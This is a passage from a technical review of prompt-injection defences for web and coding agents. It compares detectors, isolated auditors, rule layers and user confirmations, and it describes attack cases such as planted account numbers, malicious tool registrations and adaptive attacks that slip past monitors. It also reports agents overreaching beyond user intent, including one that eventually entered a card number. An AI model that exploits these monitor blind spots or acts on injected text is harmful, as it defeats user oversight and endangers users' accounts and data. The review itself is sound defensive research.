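Most of the disagreement already appears with fixed attacks, so adaptation can't be its only cause. In the later test, PromptArmor barely reduced the success of plain injections. On one dataset, the adaptive attack needed an average of only 1.015 rounds against PromptArmor, so it hardly had to adapt.

The size of the model may explain much of the difference. Geng and colleagues ran all defences with their default settings. If PromptArmor also used Qwen3-4B, the poor result isn't surprising, because Shi and colleagues had found that small models do badly. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B missed 27% of injections and the 0.6-billion-parameter version flagged 63% of harmless texts. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors.

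The choice of benchmark also affects the results. When Geng and colleagues ran PromptArmor on AgentDojo, it lowered the success rate of a fixed attack from 42% to 6%, although the agent also completed fewer tasks. AgentDojo's attacks use well-known, conspicuous wording. In the later study's own datasets, a model wrote each injection to fit the surrounding text, which makes it harder to detect.

The evidence on PromptArmor's performance on web pages conflicts. Geng and colleagues found that it had no effect on WASP, where 37% of attacks succeeded with or without it. Cao and colleagues found that it flagged 99% of the attacked WASP pages. On WARD-Test, however, they found that it caught only 53% of the attacked pages, and their results imply that it also flagged about 45% of the harmless ones. Its high score on WASP may therefore reflect a tendency to flag pages of that kind, whether or not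 they contain an attack.

Cao and colleagues also report that adaptive attacks succeeded 92% of the time against PromptArmor. Their figures for all 13 datasets exactly match those in *PIArena*, so they presumably come from there and aren't independent confirmation.

The original adaptive test is weak evidence in the other direction. Shi and colleagues used software that revises attacks according to how often they succeed. The attacks it developed against agents with PromptArmor worked only 37% of the time even with the defence removed, compared with 70% for attacks developed against undefended agents. PromptArmor also missed fewer of the attacks developed against it (2.3%) than of the others (4.9%). The software apparently failed to find PromptArmor's weaknesses, which a better search might have found.

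The two studies are therefore compatible. A strong model with a good prompt can detect familiar injections that it might follow as an agent. A small model probably can't do this reliably. Neither study shows how well a strong prompted model would perform against a capable adaptive attacker or against web page text aimed at the detector.

### How much depends on the attacker

Results from other detectors give reason for caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three injection detectors. Testing with a fixed list of attacks can't reveal this weakness. The attacker in the paper's test received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have.

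The attacker's strength can also change the result considerably. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that an existing attack tool succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while a new one succeeded in 6 of 80 with at most 25 queries to the defending model. Its strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, still found successful injections against current models. Attacks were stronger when the attacker could read the defending model's reasoning. An auditor's written explanations can help developers and the agent, but they may also help an attacker who can obtain them.

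Better detection of instructions won't help much when the attacker only supplies false information. Geng and colleagues tested this by planting false answers in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and 82% with PromptArmor. Attention Tracker was the only detector that stopped nearly all of these attacks, but it made the system useless even when there was no attack. To catch a false price or address, a monitor needs a trusted source to compare it with, such as the facts that users give Supervisor.

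Checks outside the model have held up better under adaptive attack so far. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack on agents protected by Progent's tool rules succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack. This was one hand-written attack, so a stronger attacker might do better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a more persistent attacker, which tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a check in ordinary program code let no secrets leak in 15,000 attacks. That check was much simpler than an auditor's task, because it didn't require deciding whether an action served the user's task.

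## Auditors that are not shown the page

Training makes an auditor harder to mislead, but designers can also keep the attacker's text away from it. An auditor that never receives page text can't follow an instruction hidden there. It receives only the user's request $p_u$ and a description $m(a_t)$ of the proposed action:

$y \sim p(y \mid p_u, m(a_t))$

An attacker who controls the page can still change the agent's action but can't justify it to the auditor. Suppose the user wants a T-shirt, and an injected review persuades the agent to open the user's mailbox. The auditor receives the request for a T-shirt and the mailbox's address but not the review's reason for going there, so it can easily tell that the address is unrelated to the request.

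### Isolating the planner

The idea of hiding the page from the auditor comes from systems that hide untrusted text from the planning model. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes data between them, and the privileged model refers to that data only by name. For example, it can request a summary of "VAR1" and have the software display the result, "VAR2", without seeing either. The quarantined model's output may go directly to the privileged model only when software can check it against a fixed list of categories.

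Willison himself called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model can undo the protection.

It also has a gap, which Google DeepMind's CaMeL addresses. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, repeats an example from the CaMeL paper in which the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an injection in the notes can replace it with the attacker's. The assistant then follows the user's plan but sends the document to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a program, and the software that runs it records where each value came from. Because the address came from the notes, a policy can require the user's approval before the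 email is sent. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and users may start approving everything out of habit.

A web agent's planner usually needs to read the page to decide what to click. Chrome therefore lets the planner read the page but doesn't show it to the model that checks the planner's decisions.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that checks each action the planning model proposes before the browser carries it out. It decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. Parker says it receives only metadata about the action and no "unfiltered untrustworthy web content", but he doesn't list the metadata. An action type and a web address would be enough to recognize the trip to the mailbox, but the critic would need more to tell one click on a shop's page from another. The button's label would help,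 but it is page text. Parker's description excludes only "unfiltered" content, so the critic might still receive some text of this kind.

If the critic rejects an action, the browser doesn't carry it out. The critic sends feedback to the planning model, which can revise its plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user. A planning model under an attacker's influence therefore gets more than one attempt, though Parker doesn't say how many.

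Google defends the design by arguing that the critic "has less context, but it also has a simpler job". The planner has to understand the page and work out how to complete the task, while the critic only approves or rejects actions. This is convincing for actions unrelated to the task, but less so when the right answer depends on the page. For example, if a shop has pre-selected a paid membership, a critic that receives only "place order" cannot detect the added charge.

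Google has published no recall, false positive rate or attack success rate for the critic. It runs automated attacks against the agent and uses the success rate to judge each change to the system, but it keeps those figures to itself. Chrome's agent, called auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. In August, Berschadski described the same isolated critic, again limited to metadata and again without results. When Google extended auto browse to subscribers in India in October, it was still warning that web pages can contain instructions meant to manipulate agents, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

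### A bill with an unfamiliar account number

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a drawback of isolation. A user asks an agent to "pay the bill from bills.txt". The file contains an account number that the agent has never used, and the agent proposes a transfer to it. An isolated auditor receives the request, the account number and the amount, which all look reasonable.

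Now suppose an attacker has added a different account number to the file, and the agent uses that one. The auditor receives the same input with different digits. If nothing else distinguishes the two cases, it must block both equally often:

$P(\text{block} \mid \text{planted number}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{genuine number})$

On such payments, the auditor's recall equals its false positive rate. If it stops 90% of the planted numbers, it also stops 90% of the genuine ones. A better model wouldn't help, because nothing in the auditor's input distinguishes planted numbers from genuine ones. The auditor could refer every such payment to the user, who would then have to open the file and find the right number.

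Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, measured a related drawback in agents that use tools. Their isolated planner receives the user's instruction and the available tools, then lists the actions it expects. The monitor allows an action that exactly matches an expected one and blocks any tool that isn't in the expected actions. With exact matching alone, no attacks succeeded, but the monitor also blocked 27% of harmless cases in one part of the test and 38% in the other. Often the agent had only written an argument differently, such as "lastweek" for "last_week".

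Gong and Deng therefore have a second model review actions that use an expected tool with unexpected arguments. This reduced the false positive rates to 1.0% and 3.3%. Still no attacks succeeded, whereas 72.8% did without a defence. However, the benchmark has 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so most attacks probably called a tool that the task didn't need, and those are the easiest for an isolated auditor to catch. The second model would review a planted account number in a payment that the user requested, but it doesn't receive the file either. It does receive the agent's reasoning, which may repeat false claims from the file.

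### Agent-Sentry: short excerpts for the judge

Agent-Sentry resolves cases like the bill by giving its auditor a small amount of untrusted text. It first has the agent report where it got each argument of a tool call. The source can be the user's request or the result of an earlier call, and the agent also reports whether it copied the value, derived it or made it up. The system classifies each tool that retrieves data as trusted or untrusted. An email agent's contact list is trusted, for example, but incoming emails are not. Three layers then check any call that has an outside effect:

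1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as which tools ran earlier and what share of the arguments came from untrusted sources. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes anything in between to the next layer. It doesn't interpret the retrieved text. An alternative version replaces the learned classifier with rules.
2. An allowlist contains recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier harmless runs. This layer allows calls whose values are familiar and come from trusted sources, and passes on the rest.
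3. A language model, the judge, receives the user's request, the proposed call, the source of each argument, a few earlier calls and a short excerpt from each untrusted source that supplied a value. Tags mark the excerpts as data, and the judge's instructions tell it to treat any command inside them as a sign of an attack.

In the bill example, the classifier reaches no decision because the account number came from an untrusted file. The allowlist doesn't contain the number, so the judge reads the excerpt. The judge should allow the payment if the number appears in an ordinary description of the bill, and block it if the number appears in an instruction to use another account.

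Sequeira and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs of seven tool-using agents. They built a benchmark of 5,380 runs and also used tasks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The table shows averages over the seven agents.

| Setup | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, learned classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Own benchmark, rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
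| Existing benchmarks, learned classifier trained on the new one | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Existing benchmarks, rules derived from the new one | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Own benchmark, judge alone with a tuned prompt | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Own benchmark, judge alone with an untuned prompt | 82.0% | 75.5% |

The drop on the existing benchmarks may occur because their requests leave every sensitive value to an untrusted source, as in the bill example, while most requests in the new benchmark state at least one such value directly. The older tasks also contain unfamiliar sequences of tools. The paper's abstract gives better figures for the existing benchmarks, with 95.1% of harmless runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked, but the researchers got those figures by testing on the same runs from which they had derived the rules and the allowlist.

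With a tuned prompt, the judge alone did about as well as the whole system. The other layers help mainly by keeping most decisions from reaching the judge. With the learned classifier, only 3.1% of actions reached it, but 15% did for the shopping agent, whose values often come from product listings. That agent also had the lowest share of attacks blocked, at 90.3%.

Both stricter alternatives in the comparison blocked more harmless work on at least one benchmark. On the existing benchmarks, CaMeL stopped 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of harmless runs. On the new benchmark, Progent's fixed rules stopped 97.7% of attacks and allowed 69.2% of harmless runs, partly because the same email address can be the right recipient in one task and the attacker's choice in another.

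The excerpts let the attacker's text reach the judge, which isolation had prevented. The tags only help if the judge respects them. Sequeira and colleagues tested ordinary injections worded in three ways and blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of each kind, but they report no attacks aimed at the judge. They also acknowledge that the judge can't reliably detect a realistic fake invoice, because the invoice contains no suspicious command.

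The system also relies on the agent to report its sources, and an injection may already have influenced the agent. When the agent claims to have copied a value from a trusted source, software checks whether the value appears there and whether it also appears in untrusted text. This check is harder for values the agent derived from several sources.

### Page text inside the action

An auditor that receives no page excerpts can still receive page text through the action, or false claims through the agent's explanation of it. The browser can supply some facts directly, such as the destination's address. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the agent's explanations with facts held by the server.

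Isolation doesn't protect against false information that leads to a plausible action. In a case from *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), a false claim about a competing product leads an agent to install the attacker's product instead. The claim contains no instruction, and the installation serves the user's stated goal, so a task-alignment check allows the installation. An isolated auditor is even less able to catch the error than one that sees the page, because it can't examine the claim.

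### Who decides what is trusted

A system can withhold untrusted text only if it can identify that text. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang et al., 2026) argues that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL assume this ability, and that browsers can't yet fully provide it. The paper examines WebMCP, a draft standard that lets a website offer an agent named tools, such as "checkout", so that the agent doesn't have to look for the right button. Chrome's guidance warns that such tools can be used to manipulate agents (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

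A shop's own code and the advertising and analytics scripts it loads all run under the shop's origin. Any of them can register a tool, and the agent's tool list doesn't show which script registered each one. A system that trusts everything from the shop's origin therefore also trusts any tool an advertising script registers.

WebMCP-Phalanx adds a browser layer that gives each script a credential for the tools it registers, so other scripts can no longer remove or replace those tools. Lee and colleagues emulated this layer in JavaScript. Attempts to remove or replace tools succeeded in all 20 trials without the credentials and in none with them. However, a malicious script also gets a valid credential when it registers its own tool, so the browser labels that tool as trusted. The table shows how many of 80 injections succeeded when the attacker's text was in a tool's description or in the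 result the tool returned.

| Defence | Text in the description | Text in the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust labels | 71 | 38 |
| Trust labels and a quarantined model | 0 | 2 |

The labels alone made almost no difference. The improvement came from a quarantined model that checks the descriptions and results for injections. Text that passes this check goes on to the privileged model, and Willison's original pattern forbids this. The quarantined model therefore works much like a page detector, and an attacker can adapt to it. When Lee and colleagues gave an attacker the quarantined model's prompt and feedback on each attempt, 15 of 16 attacks on the description check succeeded, typically after one revision. The successful attacks used the tool's name, which the privileged model could act on before the check had finished. An isolated auditor would probably receive a tool's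 name too, as part of the action's metadata.

Trust labels also have to follow text after the agent has read it. In another test, a malicious tool's output still influenced the agent on the next page. Deleting the tool lowered the attack success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the output remained in the agent's history. When the system also revoked the output's trusted status, the rate fell to zero.

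Lee and colleagues recommend that browsers record which script registered each tool, and that websites declare which scripts they trust. A browser can't work out which scripts a website trusts, since a shop may load an advertiser's script without wanting agents to rely on it.

### A comparison with coding agents

Coding agents run commands and edit files instead of operating websites, so their results may not carry over to web agents, but they have the published figures that Chrome's critic lacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A separate detector scans the results for injections and warns the agent.

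In Anthropic's published tests of this design, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the tool results and the agent's messages. The classifier did worse on the overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations influenced its verdict. When the user's messages were removed as well, the classifier had fewer misses but blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. These findings support Google's view that an auditor can do well with little context, though Anthropic doesn't give figures for the variants. Anthropic also accepts the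 same limitation as in the bill example. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for its coding agent, Codex. It says the reviewer receives relevant tool outputs as well as the user's messages. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the reviewer caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in three categories of attack, and 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. The paper also reports cases in which attackers could mislead the reviewer into approving a command. The companies used different test cases, so these figures don't show which design is better.

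*ActGuard* (2026) goes further and gives its auditor every earlier tool result. The table compares the designs.

| Auditor | Outside text it receives |
|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | None, except what the action's metadata may contain |
| Claude Code's classifier | None, except what the tool calls contain |
| Agent-Sentry's judge | Short marked excerpts from sources that supplied an argument |
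| Codex's reviewer | Relevant tool outputs |
| ActGuard's verifier | All earlier tool results |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, that ran the same 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. The evaluation is a weak test of Claude Code's classifier, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to catch, since 19.03% succeeded without it. Blake Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a later attack, not in this test set, that worked against auto mode in most of a small number of runs.

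An auditor can also be given context from sources that an attacker can't write to. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. An auditor for payments could compare an account number with the user's saved payees, which would resolve the bill example whenever the user had paid the same company before.

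## Combining rules, auditors and user confirmation

A simple rule can compare an account number with a list of saved payees without using a language model. Designers usually run checks like this first, send the cases they can't settle to an auditor, and ask the user to confirm steps with serious consequences. This order saves time and money, but the auditor never receives the actions that the rules settle.

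### Rules first, then an auditor

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor that applies rules first and then an auditor. It checks software agents' shell commands, file operations and network requests, not clicks on web pages. Each of its 170 rules checks the proposed action for a pattern and gives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. A warning still lets the action through, "review" refers it to a person or a second policy, and a block is final. In the standard sequence, the auditor examines only actions that the rules marked "warn" or "review", and it can make a verdict stricter but not milder.

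An action that matches no rule goes ahead without reaching the auditor, even though it may be unmatched only because nobody thought to write a rule for it. An operator can change the default to "review", but then every unmatched action needs a review, even if the auditor considers it safe.

Yang also measured a stricter version, in which the auditor (DeepSeek-V3) examined everything the rules had not blocked. The 300 test actions included 129 that the monitor should block and 133 that it should allow.

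| Setup | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% | 1.7 ms |
| Auditor alone | 2.3% | 7.5% | 1,345 ms |
| Both, with the stricter verdict counting | 0.8% | 9.0% | 1,461 ms |

The 0.8% is a single action. Many of the extra false alarms came from routine commands, such as copying files to a staging server, because the auditor had too little information about the project to recognize them as routine. Yang wrote the rules and labeled the test actions, so the rules probably look better here than they would elsewhere.

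In a pilot, Yang sent only "warn" and "review" cases to the auditor. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and about 30% of the increase in false alarms. The second figure is puzzling because Yang counts any warning on a safe action as a false alarm, so the auditor could not have added any by examining actions the rules had already flagged.

### What browser agents ask the user to confirm

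According to Parker, Chrome's agent asks the user for confirmation in three cases. It needs permission to open sensitive sites, such as banking or medical records sites, which the browser identifies from a fixed list. It also asks before signing in with a saved password, which the model can't read. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the step to the user.

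The site list works even if an injection controls the agent. Asking the user to confirm consequential steps is less reliable, because something first has to recognize that a click is consequential, and the auditors in WebGuard often failed to do so. These confirmations supplement Chrome's parallel injection classifier and the User Alignment Critic.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes similar confirmations in ChatGPT Atlas. On sensitive sites, Watch Mode also pauses the agent if the user switches away from the tab. The agent therefore works only while the page is in front of the user, though they may still not be paying attention.

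Anthropic's browser agent has stricter limits. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions in every mode. The agent always asks before it grants an authorization or enters potentially sensitive information. In automatic mode, a safety check reviews every action, and after repeated blocks the agent goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic doesn't say whether software outside the model enforces the prohibitions.

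### Blocking if either check objects, or only if both do

AgentTrust's stricter version flags an action if either the rules or the auditor flags it. This reduces misses, but the combined false alarm rate of 9.0% is nearly the sum of the separate rates, 2.3% and 7.5%.

Claude Code's auto mode allows a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, and edits to files inside the project, without calling a model. For other actions, a fast classifier answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same input again with written reasoning, and auto mode blocks the action only if this second check flags it too.

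| Stages | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast classifier, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses in the small set of overreaching actions. If these rates applied to the earlier example of 10,000 steps, 10 of them harmful, the fast classifier alone would raise about 850 false alarms and miss 0.7 harmful steps. Both stages together would raise 40 false alarms and miss 1.7 harmful steps. One more missed step may be acceptable in exchange for 810 fewer interruptions if the step is easy to undo, but not if it empties a bank account.

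### Why two checks miss more than multiplication suggests

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of harmful actions, and either can block. Together they miss 1% only if their errors are independent. With miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between the misses, the combined miss rate is

$m_{12} = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$

For two checks that each miss 10% of actions they should catch, this gives $0.01 + 0.09\rho$. A correlation of 0.3 raises the combined miss rate from 1% to 3.7%. At a correlation of 1, both checks miss exactly the same actions and the rate stays at 10%, so the second check adds only its own false alarms.

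Two checks tend to make errors on the same cases when they use the same model or rely on the same evidence, so giving them different evidence should help. For example, Chrome's classifier reads the page, while its critic doesn't. Anthropic makes the same argument for Claude Code's scan of tool results and its isolated classifier.

Some attacks, such as the planted account number in the earlier bill example, can still get past both kinds of check. An adaptive attacker can also search for text that gets past every layer at once.

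### Three monitors with the same blind spot

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on the same 190 recordings of coding agents. An agent produced five recordings for each of 38 rules taken from real software projects, such as running the tests before committing a change. In two of the five, the agent obeys the rule, sometimes only narrowly. In the other three, it breaks the rule through a direct tool call, a script, or a supporting file that looks harmless from the outside.

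Three of the monitors examine tool calls. The fourth, ActPlane, works inside the operating system, where it attaches labels to programs, files and network connections. The labels spread as information moves, so the rules that apply to the agent still apply to a script it starts.

| Monitor | Correct outcomes | Violations corrected (of 114) | Errors on obedient recordings (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
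| Pattern rules | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
| Model judge | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Information-flow tracking on tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A monitor that never intervened would have scored 40%, because 76 of the 190 recordings contain no violation. The first three monitors did only slightly better. They missed almost every violation hidden in a supporting file, because the tool call itself looked harmless. Running all three together would probably still miss these violations, although Zheng and colleagues didn't test combinations.

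The explanation for a block matters too, because a violation counts as corrected in the table only if the agent complied after the monitor intervened. When ActPlane returned only a generic error, it detected nearly as many violations, but corrections fell from 86 to 27.

These results concern coding agents, and ActPlane itself wouldn't solve the problem for web agents, because a click takes effect on a website's server, which the user's operating system can't observe. In a separate safety test, ActPlane missed some file uploads and database changes inside other services for a similar reason. Web monitors can have a similar blind spot. If a keyword rule and an auditor both rely on a button's label, they may both miss that the label is misleading, whereas a check on the resulting network request could catch it.

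### Harmful tasks made of harmless-looking steps

Many attacks on web agents are also hard to recognize at the last moment. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-source web-agent setups with seven language models and traced where each attack failed. A harness is the software around the model that interprets the request, captures the page and carries out actions. In every setup, fewer than 5% of the page-based attacks that reached the execution stage failed there, and in four of the six setups none did.

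By that stage, an attack has become a click on a button or an entry in a visible field. Typing a card number is normal at a checkout but not on a course-selection form, so judging the action requires knowing the task. However, none of the setups had a dedicated safety check at this stage, so the result measures incidental refusals and doesn't show how many attacks a good auditor would catch.

One agent's planner normally received only another model's version of the task. When Wu and colleagues also gave it the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks that failed during planning rose from 19% to 44%.

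Some pages caused unsafe actions without any attack text, just an inappropriate element such as the card field on the course form. In the test of deceptive page designs, one version of Browser Use took the unsafe action on 41% of these pages, compared with 36% of pages with deceptive text. Wu and colleagues suggest that obvious attack text sometimes makes a model more cautious.

An agent can also become less cautious after repeated attempts at a task. In one case, an agent filled in a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It refused to enter the number at first, but it didn't recognize that its submission had succeeded and kept refilling the form. Eventually it treated the number as necessary and entered it, even though the instruction not to give out sensitive information was in its prompt throughout.

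A monitor that blocks an action and lets the agent try again should limit the number of attempts. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session.

### Delay and cost per step

Running a page detector in parallel with the planner saves time, but an action auditor's delay can't be hidden this way. Let $t_p$ be the planning time, $t_d$ the detector's time and $t_a$ the auditor's time. The time per step, apart from the action itself, is

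$T_{\text{one after another}} = t_p + t_d + t_a, \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(t_p, t_d) + t_a$

In its first test, WebAgentGuard took 3.2 seconds per page, and the fastest agent took 5.4 seconds to choose an action. Suppose an auditor adds 1.4 seconds, roughly what AgentTrust's auditor took for short commands. If all three ran one after another, each step would take 10.0 seconds. Running WebAgentGuard while the agent chooses its action would cut that to 6.8 seconds and save about a minute over 20 steps. An auditor that reads a whole web page would probably take longer than 1.4 seconds.

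Rules shorten the average delay only if they decide many cases. On a second set of 630 actions, AgentTrust's stricter version had a median delay of 8.6 milliseconds, but more than half of the actions were dangerous, and the rules immediately blocked most of the dangerous ones. The auditor took about 1.6 seconds for each of the other actions. In ordinary use, nearly every action is harmless, so rules that only block would leave almost all actions to the auditor. Rules that allow safe actions, like the fixed list in Claude Code, save much more time.

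An auditor that rereads the agent's whole history at each step also has more to read as the session goes on. AgentTrust can instead send only the new text and a summary of the previous verdict. In a simulation of 50-turn sessions, this reduced the estimated input from about 750,000 tokens (word fragments) to 96,000. Yang didn't run a model in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether the verdicts would stay as accurate. The reduction would probably be smaller for a web agent, since much of the page can change at each step.

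To save computation, Claude Code writes out its reasoning only when the fast classifier flags an action. In Claude in Chrome, the automatic checks count towards the user's usage limit.

### When a check gives no verdict

When its auditor is unreachable or returns a garbled answer, AgentTrust gives the verdict "review" instead of allowing or blocking the action, and automated tests verify this behavior. But someone has to be available to review the action, and by default AgentTrust still allows actions that match no rule.

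*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) found that page content can greatly delay a reasoning auditor, which forces a system with a time limit to fail open or fail closed.

Failing closed at every step can interrupt many tasks even without an attack. If 0.5% of checks time out independently, about 10% of 20-step tasks will stop at least once. A system could fail open for scrolling and fail closed for payments, provided that a fixed rule can tell them apart when the auditor is unavailable.

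Parallel checks raise the same problem when the agent is ready to act before the detector has finished. Waiting slows the agent down, but if it acts immediately, the detector may find the injection too late. Parker doesn't say whether Chrome waits.

### How carefully users check confirmations

User confirmation works only if the user reads the prompt. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people approve without reading.

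An experiment with 1,053 paid software testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, whereas Claude Code's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

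Anthropic ran this study to support making auto mode the default, and the testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects. Even so, the low detection rate is a serious problem for any monitor that depends on frequent user confirmation.

The testers were also a poor backup for the classifier. They caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Together, the testers and the classifier would have missed 10.4% of the commands, only slightly less than the 11.0% the classifier missed alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have missed 9.5%.

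This affects whether a monitor should block an action or ask the user about it. The monitor in the earlier example flags 9.5 harmful steps and about 200 harmless ones. Blocking every flagged step would stop all 9.5 harmful ones. Asking a user who is as inattentive as the testers would stop only about 1.3 of them, and the 200 false alarms may make the user even less attentive.

Asking users fewer questions about larger decisions may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Users can also check a shop, an item and a total more easily than a shell command. Anthropic's experiment didn't test purchases, so it doesn't show how many people would notice a wrong total.
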